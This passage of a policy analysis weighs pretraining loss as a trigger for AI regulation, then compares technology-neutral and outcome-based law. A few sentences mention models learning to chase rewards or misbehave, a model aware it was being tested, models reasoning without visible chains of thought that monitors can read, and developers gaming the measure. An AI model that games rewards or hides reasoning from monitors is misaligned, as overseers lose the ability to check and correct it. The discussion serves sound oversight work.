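Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity (pretraining loss on another scale) and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI employees soon said this was not yet a specific proposal (Davidmanheim,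 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, links the timing to two pieces of news. First, METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, probably mostly because of AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling. Then an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and many researchers concluded that such a model could also improve how developers train AI.

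Pachocki had in mind a voluntary limit on development. A legislature could also use pretraining loss, as it now uses compute, to decide which developers have legal duties.

### How the measure works

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

Loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

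Perplexity = e^loss

Suppose two invented models read the same four tokens of a computer program.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct token, four times in a row | 0.5, 0.25, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Perplexity | 2.24 | 1.74 |

Model A's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Model B predicts better, so its loss is lower. A limit on loss is therefore a minimum, which a model crosses when its loss falls below it.

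OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the loss levels that Pachocki associates with new abilities. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Large advances in hacking and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving long-open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 40% to 47%.

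Pachocki expects further major abilities to emerge between losses of 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which ones. OpenAI could reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732, so at the recent rate it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

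Loss has a clear advantage over compute when pretraining becomes more efficient. Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations to reach a loss of 0.80 one year and only 10^25 the next. A compute threshold at 10^26 misses the second model, while a loss threshold at 0.80 covers both. This holds whether the saving came from a better design, better data or a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss was a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

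### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the equivalent figures for Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2 later reached 0.237. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225.

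*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so comparing these numbers is meaningless. Taken at face value, they would put Claude 1 far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761. Part of the difference comes from how models divide text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 1.2, while the one that divides it into 150 has a loss per token of 0.8. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

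Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this distortion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily prepare a shared text for testing every company's models (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Until someone does, outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and the last of the three Sonnets, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, including the unreleased models. The decline therefore sped up about 2.4-fold, compared with sevenfold for OpenAI.

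Even one company's curve may be misleading. OpenAI changed how its models divide text between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company's chart does not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The first objection to using it as a limit is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table shows pretraining loss beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index. Losses for the GPT and o-series models are on OpenAI's scale, and losses for the Claude models are on Anthropic's.

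| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the similar gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

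Pachocki had also named this weakness, which affected several years of progress. Mowshowitz observes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training. In 2026 the pattern reversed. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss was falling several times faster than before, while growth in its capability scores had not sped up nearly as much. The same fall in loss can therefore come with different gains in ability.

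The second objection is that developers can make loss look worse than it should. They can change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or use a test format that the model has rarely seen. These changes need not weaken the model once reinforcement learning is complete, and they cost almost nothing because customers do not pay for low pretraining loss. By contrast, a company can lower a capability score only by selling a worse product or lying about it.

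The formula shows that a small manipulation would be enough. If a model gives a probability of one in ten billion to just one correct token in every thousand, that token alone adds 0.023 to the average loss, about as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a single year before 2026. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might find it harder to judge a company that switched to predicting several tokens at once, which it could have good technical reasons to do. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures.

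Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, or lead them to slip ordinary text prediction into the later stage, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with rewards, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Larger pretrained models also seem to generalise better from alignment training. In automated audits of four recent models, larger models scored lower for misbehaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

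Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is thin. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2, the best behaved of them, was also the most aware that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also has risks. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for overseers to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. The objection is also weaker against a threshold that only triggers testing, because a developer would have less reason to redesign its training to avoid a test than to avoid a ban.

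### How much progress continues at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure what a limit on loss would miss. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Outsiders can run their pretrained versions, so Ivanov could measure each model's loss on the same text and adjust for differences in tokenization. All the text was newer than the models' training data.

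Ivanov then fitted the equation

Score = a + b × loss + c × release date

where the score is the finished model's result on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The value of c shows how much models improve each year when loss stays the same. It came out at 6.9 points, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This partly answers a criticism of OpenAI's chart, which is that recent models may do well on it simply because developers now train them on more code.

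On this estimate, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because the developers in the sample were free to improve pretraining, and under a cap they would put that effort into post-training. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the cap.

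Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models, whose developers publish neither the pretrained versions nor comparable losses. The leading companies may get more from post-training than open-weight developers do, or they may instead get less, because open-weight developers can distil stronger closed models. Part of the open-weight developers' improvement at a fixed loss may therefore depend on the closed models' better pretraining, and a cap on everyone would slow that source of improvement too.

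### Several measures and outside evaluators

Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan proposed in reply that developers keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved.

A rule with several measures must also specify whether a model has to cross one limit or all of them. Suppose the rule sets a loss limit of 0.89 and a score limit of 145. GPT-4.5 crosses only the first and o3 only the second. The rule covers both models if crossing either limit is enough, but neither if a model must cross both. A rule that requires crossing only one limit is also harder to evade, because a developer who inflated a model's loss would still have to keep its score under the limit. The capability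 score would need the most updating, because the benchmarks behind it saturate.

Outside evaluators would check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and could test models before release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for capabilities research, to give evaluators time to work.

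The METR report on Anthropic shows that such access can be limited. Kahn writes that Anthropic did not let METR examine how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research. METR also could not publish Anthropic's assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. A law that relied on embedded evaluators would have to specify what they may see and what they may publish.

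### Loss as a legal trigger

In 2026, a loss threshold would probably have stayed useful longer than a compute threshold. A loss threshold of 0.26 on Anthropic's scale, set after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have covered all five named 2026 models whose losses 机器之心 reports, while a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released that year. But a loss threshold would have worked badly in 2024 and 2025, since one set at 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have missed both o1 and o3. Loss thresholds therefore go out of date faster when progress comes from later stages of training than when it comes from pretraining.

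Ivanov estimates that the best performance a model can reach at a given loss rises by about 6.9 points a year. At that rate, performance would rise by 15.5 points, the gap between GPT-4o and o1, in a little over two years. The threshold would then be well out of date, even if pretraining had not improved.

Pretraining loss does not capture progress from reinforcement learning, inference compute or the software tools around a model. Reinforcement learning is the largest of these omissions. A compute threshold at least counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, if the law includes post-training as California's does. A legislature that replaced compute with loss would no longer count those operations, so it would do better to add loss as a second, alternative trigger.

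Loss would also be harder to administer. A developer can plan its training compute exactly but can only forecast its loss, and a company that rents out chips cannot confirm the loss from its records. Inspectors would need the pretrained model itself and a secret test text, which they would have to replace if it leaked. Because loss values depend on the text, replacing it would mean measuring older models again and restating the threshold, a task for a technical body with delegated power. Models that produce video or protein designs would need their own tests and thresholds.

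Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor, but no one knows where it is. If the floor on OpenAI's test were 0.65, a fall from 0.70 to 0.675 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error, though it would look small on the chart. Pachocki warns that such small falls near the floor could bring large gains in ability, so regulators would have to set successive limits closer together as loss declined, without knowing where the floor was.

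## Laws written without naming a technology

Triggers based on operations, parameters or pretraining loss go out of date as training methods change. A legislature can try to avoid this by leaving the technology out of the rule. The law of murder, for example, doesn't have to be amended when someone invents a weapon. As Bennett Moses observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), a killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device.

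*Regulating the new* (Leenes, 2026) makes a similar point about technology law in general. Most of it regulates how people use a technology, and contract and tort law have absorbed great changes since Roman times. Leenes calls the demand for new rules after each invention a knee-jerk reaction, and wants regulators to check first whether existing law is adequate. When it isn't, the legislature has to decide how much of the technology to describe.

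### What neutrality means

Advocates of technology neutrality use the term in several different senses, as Reed found in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007). Some want laws that last. Others want the same rules online and offline, or rules that encourage people to adopt a new technology. Under the EU's 2002 definition, which Whitley quotes in *On technology neutral policies for e-identity*, neutrality means that a rule should neither impose a particular type of technology nor discriminate in its favour.

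A rule can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. A threshold of 10^26 training operations fits the EU's definition fairly well, because it counts operations the same way for every model design, but it has not lasted well. A review on Jotwell describes how Reed later challenged the principle of equal treatment online and offline.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality as a trade-off. The less a law refers to particular technologies, the longer it may last, but the harder it is for people to know what it requires. The right balance depends on the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is for interpretation. AI changes quickly, which favours abstract rules, but a developer needs to know its duties before it pays for an expensive training run, which favours concrete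 ones. Koops suggests combining abstract and concrete rules, placing them at different levels of legislation, and reviewing them periodically.

### How a neutral rule goes out of date

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses argues that careful drafting cannot make most laws future-proof, using car brakes as an example. A law might require every new car to have anti-lock brakes, which would exclude any other system that worked equally well. The legislature could require cars to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. That rule would treat all existing kinds of brake equally, but it would exclude a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Lawmakers could keep making the rule more general to cover more inventions, until it required only that everyone act to preserve human life. Such a rule would never go out of date, but car makers could not tell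 from it what to build.

Rules for AI could become more general in the same way. Lawmakers could replace a compute threshold with a ban on releasing models that can carry out a serious cyberattack, then replace that ban with a duty not to endanger the public. This duty would cover every dangerous model, however its developer trained it, but developers couldn't tell from it whether to test their models or which tests to run.

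General wording can also depend on facts that nobody thought to write down. Some American states once wanted to let cattle roam freely, so they allowed farmers to claim for damage by cattle only if the farmers had put up a proper fence. This protected the cattle drivers as long as fencing a large area was too expensive. Barbed wire made fencing cheap, so farmers could enclose their land and claim for damage. The statutes then had the opposite effect from the one intended, although the meaning of their words had not changed.

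New technology can also make words ambiguous. A legislator in 1800 had no reason to define "mother", because a woman could not yet carry another woman's genetic child. Only someone who foresaw this possibility could have prevented the ambiguity, so avoiding technical terms would not have helped.

Bennett Moses therefore wants the whole legal system to adapt, with legislatures setting general goals, expert agencies writing and updating the details, and judges interpreting rules according to their purpose. Part of this plan is now out of date in the United States, because it relied on the judicial deference to agencies that the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright*.

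### The argument for laws that expire

Law professor Paul Ohm goes further and argues that it can be useful for a law to go out of date. He answers three common arguments for neutrality in an article on surveillance law in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010).

The first is that similar technologies deserve consistent treatment. Ohm agrees, but adds that different technologies deserve different treatment, and a lawmaker must study them to know which case applies. In 2007, officials asked Congress to stop distinguishing between satellite and cable calls in foreign intelligence law. They said that almost all transoceanic calls had gone by satellite when Congress wrote the law in 1978. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, called such claims exaggerated because undersea cables had also carried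 many calls. Ohm could not establish which account was right, but suspected that Congress had assumed neutrality was good in itself and so had not looked closely.

Supporters also argue that neutral laws keep up with change. Ohm replies that they keep up by expanding to cover things the legislature never considered. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications companies to make their systems easy to wiretap. The hearings dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches, but the law's wording was general. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband internet and internet calls. Universities and libraries objected that they might have to build surveillance back doors into their networks, but they lost in court.

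In surveillance law, a general statute usually leaves the details to the executive branch, which the statute is supposed to restrain. This weakens the remaining argument for general statutes, which is that Congress does not understand technology and should leave the details to experts.

Ohm prefers laws that stop applying when the technology changes, and calls them technology sunsets. A 1986 statute on devices that record whom a person telephones covered only the "numbers dialed or otherwise transmitted". It continued to work as people moved from landlines to mobile phones, but Ohm thinks it stopped working when they moved to the internet. The Justice Department asked Congress several times to widen the wording. Congress refused at first and agreed in 2001, about five years after Americans began to adopt the internet in large numbers. Ohm argues that a sunset after a fixed number of years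 would probably have come too early or too late.

The old wording had not completely expired, however, since many judges had already approved such orders for computer networks before 2001. Congress changed it in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September, a difficult time to reconsider a law calmly.

The argument is also weaker for AI developers than for government surveillance. The Justice Department wanted a clear legal power, so it had a reason to return to Congress when the old wording no longer applied. A developer benefits when a duty on it expires, so it has no reason to ask for a new one. Ohm also relies on other safeguards after a law expires, chiefly the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and telephone companies' fear of lawsuits. An AI developer may still be sued for damages after a safety rule expires, but usually only once someone has been harmed.

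Ohm recommends that lawmakers who do name a technology describe it one or two steps more generally than the product that caused concern. After news reports about an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic, Congress wrote a reporting requirement that called the tool the "DCS 1000 program". Ohm considers that too narrow and "software" far too broad, and would have written "packet-capture device". By the same reasoning, a rule on AI should not name GPT-6, but it need not cover every computer program.

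### The Stored Communications Act

The statute on recording dialled numbers was one part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Another part, the Stored Communications Act, uses much more general language. It protects messages and files that people leave with a service provider, without naming any product or network. But Congress based the Act's categories on how people used computers in 1986.

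E-mail services at the time usually kept a message only until the recipient's computer collected it. Storage was expensive, and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Businesses also sent data, such as payroll records, to outside companies that owned large computers. Congress therefore distinguished between "electronic communication services", which carry messages, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public.

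| What the provider holds | What the police need under the Act |
|---|---|
| Unopened e-mail, up to 180 days old | A warrant |
| Unopened e-mail, more than 180 days old | A subpoena or an easier court order, with notice to the customer |
| File held by a remote computing service | A subpoena or an easier court order, with notice to the customer |
| Opened e-mail left on the server | Unclear |

Web-based e-mail did not suit this arrangement. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage, so users no longer needed to delete messages. A message more than 180 days old was then more likely to have been kept on purpose than forgotten. The provider also both carried messages and stored them permanently, so it fitted both of the Act's categories.

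Judges then had to decide whether an opened message was still in "electronic storage", which includes storage "for purposes of backup protection". In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), a federal appeals court on the West Coast held that it was, because the server's copy could replace the one on the user's computer. In *United States v. Weaver* (2009), a federal court in Illinois held the opposite for Hotmail, because its users read their messages on the web and often had no other copy for the server's to back up. South Carolina's Supreme Court also found opened web mail unprotected in *Jennings v. Jennings* (2012), but its judges gave three different explanations. In *Hately v. Watts* (2019), a federal appeals court in Virginia held that opened web mail was protected, so 33 years after Congress passed the Act, its protection for an ordinary opened e-mail depended on where the case arose.

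The 180-day rule caused a different problem. Its meaning was clear, but the reason for it no longer applied. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), agents had obtained about 27,000 e-mails from a businessman's provider without a warrant. A federal appeals court in Ohio held that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed agents to obtain e-mails without one. The agents could still use the e-mails because they had relied on the Act in good faith. The ruling was binding in only four states, but large providers began to demand warrants across the country. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled reason to treat messages differently at 180 days. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to end the distinction, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

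The constitution did provide the background rule Ohm hoped for, but only after 24 years. The two parts of the 1986 law also give some support to Ohm's preference. Congress rewrote the specific provision on dialled numbers after 15 years, partly because its wording no longer clearly fitted. The general provisions on stored messages never plainly stopped applying, so prosecutors could keep using them and Congress could leave the difficulties to the courts. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, calls the 1986 law notably out of date and quotes a court that called the result "a confusing and uncertain area of the law".

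Specific wording can also cause problems when technology changes. Whitley describes rules on intercepting e-mail that relied on inspecting SMTP, the standard method of sending messages between mail servers, and ran into difficulty when people moved to web-based mail. But a reader could see at once which technology those rules depended on. The assumptions in a general statute are harder to find, because someone has to reconstruct how people used the technology when the legislature wrote it. *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* proposes doing this for privacy laws.

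### Chemical weapons and the purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, combines a general ban with lists of specific chemicals. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

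The treaty's annex also lists particular chemicals and families of chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for limited purposes, and must declare the sites that make them. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, and its controls are much lighter. Governments use the schedules to determine what to declare, and inspectors use them to determine where to go. The annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

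Chlorine, for example, is not in any of the treaty's schedules, because water companies use it everywhere and inspectors would learn little from routine declarations about a plan to misuse it. But anyone who drops it on a town has used a chemical weapon. In 2023 the treaty's organisation concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped it on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. If the ban had covered only listed chemicals, Syria could have argued that the attack was outside it.

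The purpose test also covered the Novichok nerve agents before any of them was listed. The Soviet Union developed them in secret, and a chemist from the programme published structures for them in 2008. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Until the agents were listed, however, laboratories that made small quantities of them had no duty to declare them under Schedule 1.

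The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries for the treaty's schedules in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal. The member states adopted both sets of changes in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. The procedure was much easier than amending the treaty. A change is approved if the organisation's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference decides. Countries do not have to ratify the result. The schedules had nevertheless stayed the same for 22 years, until an attack prompted members to change them. One reason for the delay may have been that a public entry would confirm which formulas work.

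The general wording has also caused problems. The Convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement" without defining the term. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception covered such gases. The member states decided only in 2021, by a divided vote, that using them this way was inconsistent with law enforcement.

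### The 2021 draft of the AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems mainly by their intended use. The draft banned a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring by governments, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These included systems for listed uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and policing, as well as safety components of regulated products. A program that ranked job applicants was high-risk whether it used a neural network or a simple statistical formula.

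The test was the system's "intended purpose", which the draft defined as the use the provider specified in its instructions and advertising. This test worked for the program that ranked job applicants. Its maker knew what the program was for, could test it on suitable data, and could explain to employers how to supervise it.

The developer of a large language model could not specify one purpose in this way, because its customers might use the same model to write advertisements, summarise medical notes or rank job applicants. If the developer named none of the listed uses, the model was not high-risk. A start-up that built a recruitment product on the model would be the provider of a high-risk system, and would have to document training data that only the model's developer had seen. The model might also have a dangerous ability outside the listed uses, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen,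 and the draft placed no general duty on the developer to look for it.

To keep the law current, the draft let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list through delegated acts, but only within the eight areas. The Commission could also update the list of techniques that defined AI, which included machine learning and statistical methods. Neither power would have helped much, because the problem was in the structure of the law rather than in the lists. The drafters had built the law on the assumption that each system has a purpose its provider can state.

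In November 2021, the member states first responded with a text that would have left general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone gave them a purpose it covered. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they agreed to apply some of the high-risk duties to such systems, with details to follow. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for separate duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. That December, the final agreement added a chapter on general-purpose models, including the presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The negotiators also dropped the list of techniques and defined AI by what a system does.

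The EU therefore made its definition of AI more neutral but had to add a chapter about one technology. Adding the chapter was fairly easy because the Act was still a draft. If lawmakers had adopted the 2021 text within a year, they would have needed to amend a law that companies were already preparing to follow.

### When a ban and a list work better together

A broad ban on its own leaves people to guess its limits, which is a serious fault in a criminal law. A clause in an American statute increased sentences for offenders with past convictions for conduct that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court applied those words in four cases between 2007 and 2011, and each time had to work out how much risk was enough. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck the clause down as too vague. A ban on AI models that pose "serious risk", without further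 detail, could meet the same objection.

*Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) points out that small companies in particular may struggle to work out which technology satisfies a rule that states only the required result. Some regulators therefore add examples of technologies that comply, which they can replace without changing the duty.

Adding a list to a ban helps most when people broadly agree that the conduct is wrong, whatever the means, but officials need something concrete to look for. The list must also not limit what the ban covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention's outdated schedules of chemicals left gaps in declarations and inspections for 22 years, but they never made a Novichok attack lawful. The Convention's easier procedure for changing the schedules mattered too, although governments still had to choose to use it.

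An AI law could follow this pattern, but it could not copy the purpose test, because few developers intend their models to cause harm, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen also helps students with their homework. Quantity would not reveal the purpose either, as it does with a tonne of nerve agent, because a single copy of a model can serve any purpose. A ban aimed at developers would have to depend on what they knew or should have found out. It might prohibit releasing a model if the developer knows, or could have discovered by reasonable testing, that it gives substantial help with an attack that could kill many people. A separate list, which a technical body could change, would state which models need which tests and at what level of compute.

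Fir, the invented model that could carry out a cyberattack, fell below the compute line, so its developer would have no duty under a list alone. Under a ban alone, if it also covered cyberattacks, the developer would be responsible for releasing Fir, but officials wouldn't know which of thousands of models to examine. With both, officials can concentrate on the listed models while Fir's developer remains responsible for a danger that reasonable testing would have revealed. This gives developers below the line a reason to look for such dangers before release, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them.

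The combination is of little use when failing to perform a duty is not wrong in itself, as with the duties in California's SB 53. Nobody thinks a small software company does wrong by not publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so no general ban could back up that duty when the compute threshold goes out of date. For such rules, the trigger alone determines who has to comply, and a legislature has to keep it current.

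## Outcome-based standards and independent verifiers

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't limit how large those risks can be. An outcome-based standard would set a limit and let each developer decide how to meet it. For example, a law could require a developer to keep the chance that a model helps cause mass deaths below one in 100,000 a year. The rule would not mention operations, parameters or pretraining loss, so better training methods would not make its wording out of date.

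American rules on flying drones over people use both a proxy for harm and a limit on the harm itself. Since 2021, one category has used weight as the proxy, covering drones of up to 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams). A heavier drone can qualify for another category if its manufacturer shows that a collision would injure a person less than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy. The manufacturer can meet this injury limit with softer materials, a parachute or a lower speed, and a laboratory can test the result.

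### Other ways to regulate the same danger

A government that wants fewer deaths from gas explosions could prescribe a practice, such as fitting a particular type of valve. It could instead make companies study their own dangers and write a plan, which *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) calls management-based regulation. SB 53 is mostly of this kind. A third option is an outcome-based standard, which the paper calls a performance-based rule. The government would set a maximum risk of death and let companies choose the valves and the plans.

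Liability also lets companies choose their own precautions, because a court makes a company pay for harm without having told it what to do beforehand. But nobody has to check those precautions until somebody sues. Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds the company's worth, since a firm worth $1 billion loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one.

An outcome-based standard still has to specify which companies it covers. In principle it could cover every company that trains a model, since most models would meet the standard easily. But proving this in advance costs money, and a firm whose model only forecasts retail demand should not have to prove that it can't help cause mass deaths. A legislature could impose the basic duty on everyone and require advance proof only above a trigger, such as an amount of training compute. Bommasani and colleagues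 call thresholds imperfect but necessary for deciding whom a policy covers. An outcome-based standard can therefore replace detailed safety rules more easily than it can replace the trigger.

### When performance standards work

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), law professor Cary Coglianese and his co-author David Lazer argued that performance standards suit cases in which officials can measure the result at reasonable cost. If officials can't do that, but the firms are similar and officials know what works, requiring a particular technology may work better. When results are hard to measure and firms differ, they favoured requiring firms to plan.

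Advanced AI fits the last description best, because developers use different methods, officials know less about those methods than the developers do, and the chance of a catastrophe is hard to measure. Coglianese also warned in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that support for performance standards rested largely on theory, with little evidence of how well they worked. Two countries have tried these standards for long enough to provide some evidence.

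### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The platform's fire walls could resist fire but not a blast, and neighbouring platforms went on sending oil and gas into the shared pipelines. The disaster killed 167 people.

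Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 and made 106 recommendations. He complained that many existing regulations imposed solutions instead of setting objectives and had fallen behind the technology. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Under regulations made in 1992, every operator had to submit a safety case, a documented argument that it had identified the ways a major accident could happen and had controlled the risks. Existing platforms could not operate after November 1995 unless the HSE had accepted their safety case.

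The operator had to reduce risks until they were "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts have long taken this to mean that a company must add a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose a blast wall would prevent half a death, on average, over a platform's life, and officials value preventing a death at £2 million, so the wall's benefit is £1 million. An operator could not refuse a wall that cost £1.5 million merely because the cost exceeded the benefit, but it could refuse one that cost £50 million.

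This wording keeps the rules partly up to date without amendment. When an invention makes a precaution cheaper, the precaution becomes reasonably practicable and operators have to adopt it. The HSE also treats a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of death as about the most a worker should normally bear, and has done so since the late 1980s. The figure has lasted because it describes harm to people and doesn't depend on how a platform works.

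No fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people. The safety cases probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because operators had strong reasons to spend more on safety after 1988 under any rules, and such disasters were rare before then too. The regime also depended on continued inspection. Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE examined nearly 100 installations and found that many operators were maintaining safety-critical equipment poorly, even though all their safety cases had been accepted.

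A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway, and BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open. An independent adviser was involved but did not prevent these failures.

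Britain could easily tell who owed the duty because it applied to all offshore installations, which are large steel or concrete structures with known operators. No comparably visible feature distinguishes AI developers whose models could cause a catastrophe from those whose models could not.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand replaced detailed local building rules with a national performance-based code under its Building Act of 1991. By 1993 the code governed new construction. It required walls to provide "adequate resistance" to outside moisture, and structural parts generally had to last at least 50 years. A builder could follow a published design that the Building Industry Authority accepted, or show that a different design would meet the code. For the inspection, the builder could go to the local council or hire a private certifier licensed by the authority.

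Builders used the new freedom to build houses in a Mediterranean style, with smooth plaster-like cladding and narrow eaves or none. Water got in through cracks and badly sealed joints, and many walls had no cavity to drain it. In 1998 the authority accepted a standard that allowed wall frames to be made of untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet. An expert group led by Don Hunn reported in 2002 that there were failures throughout the system of building and inspection.

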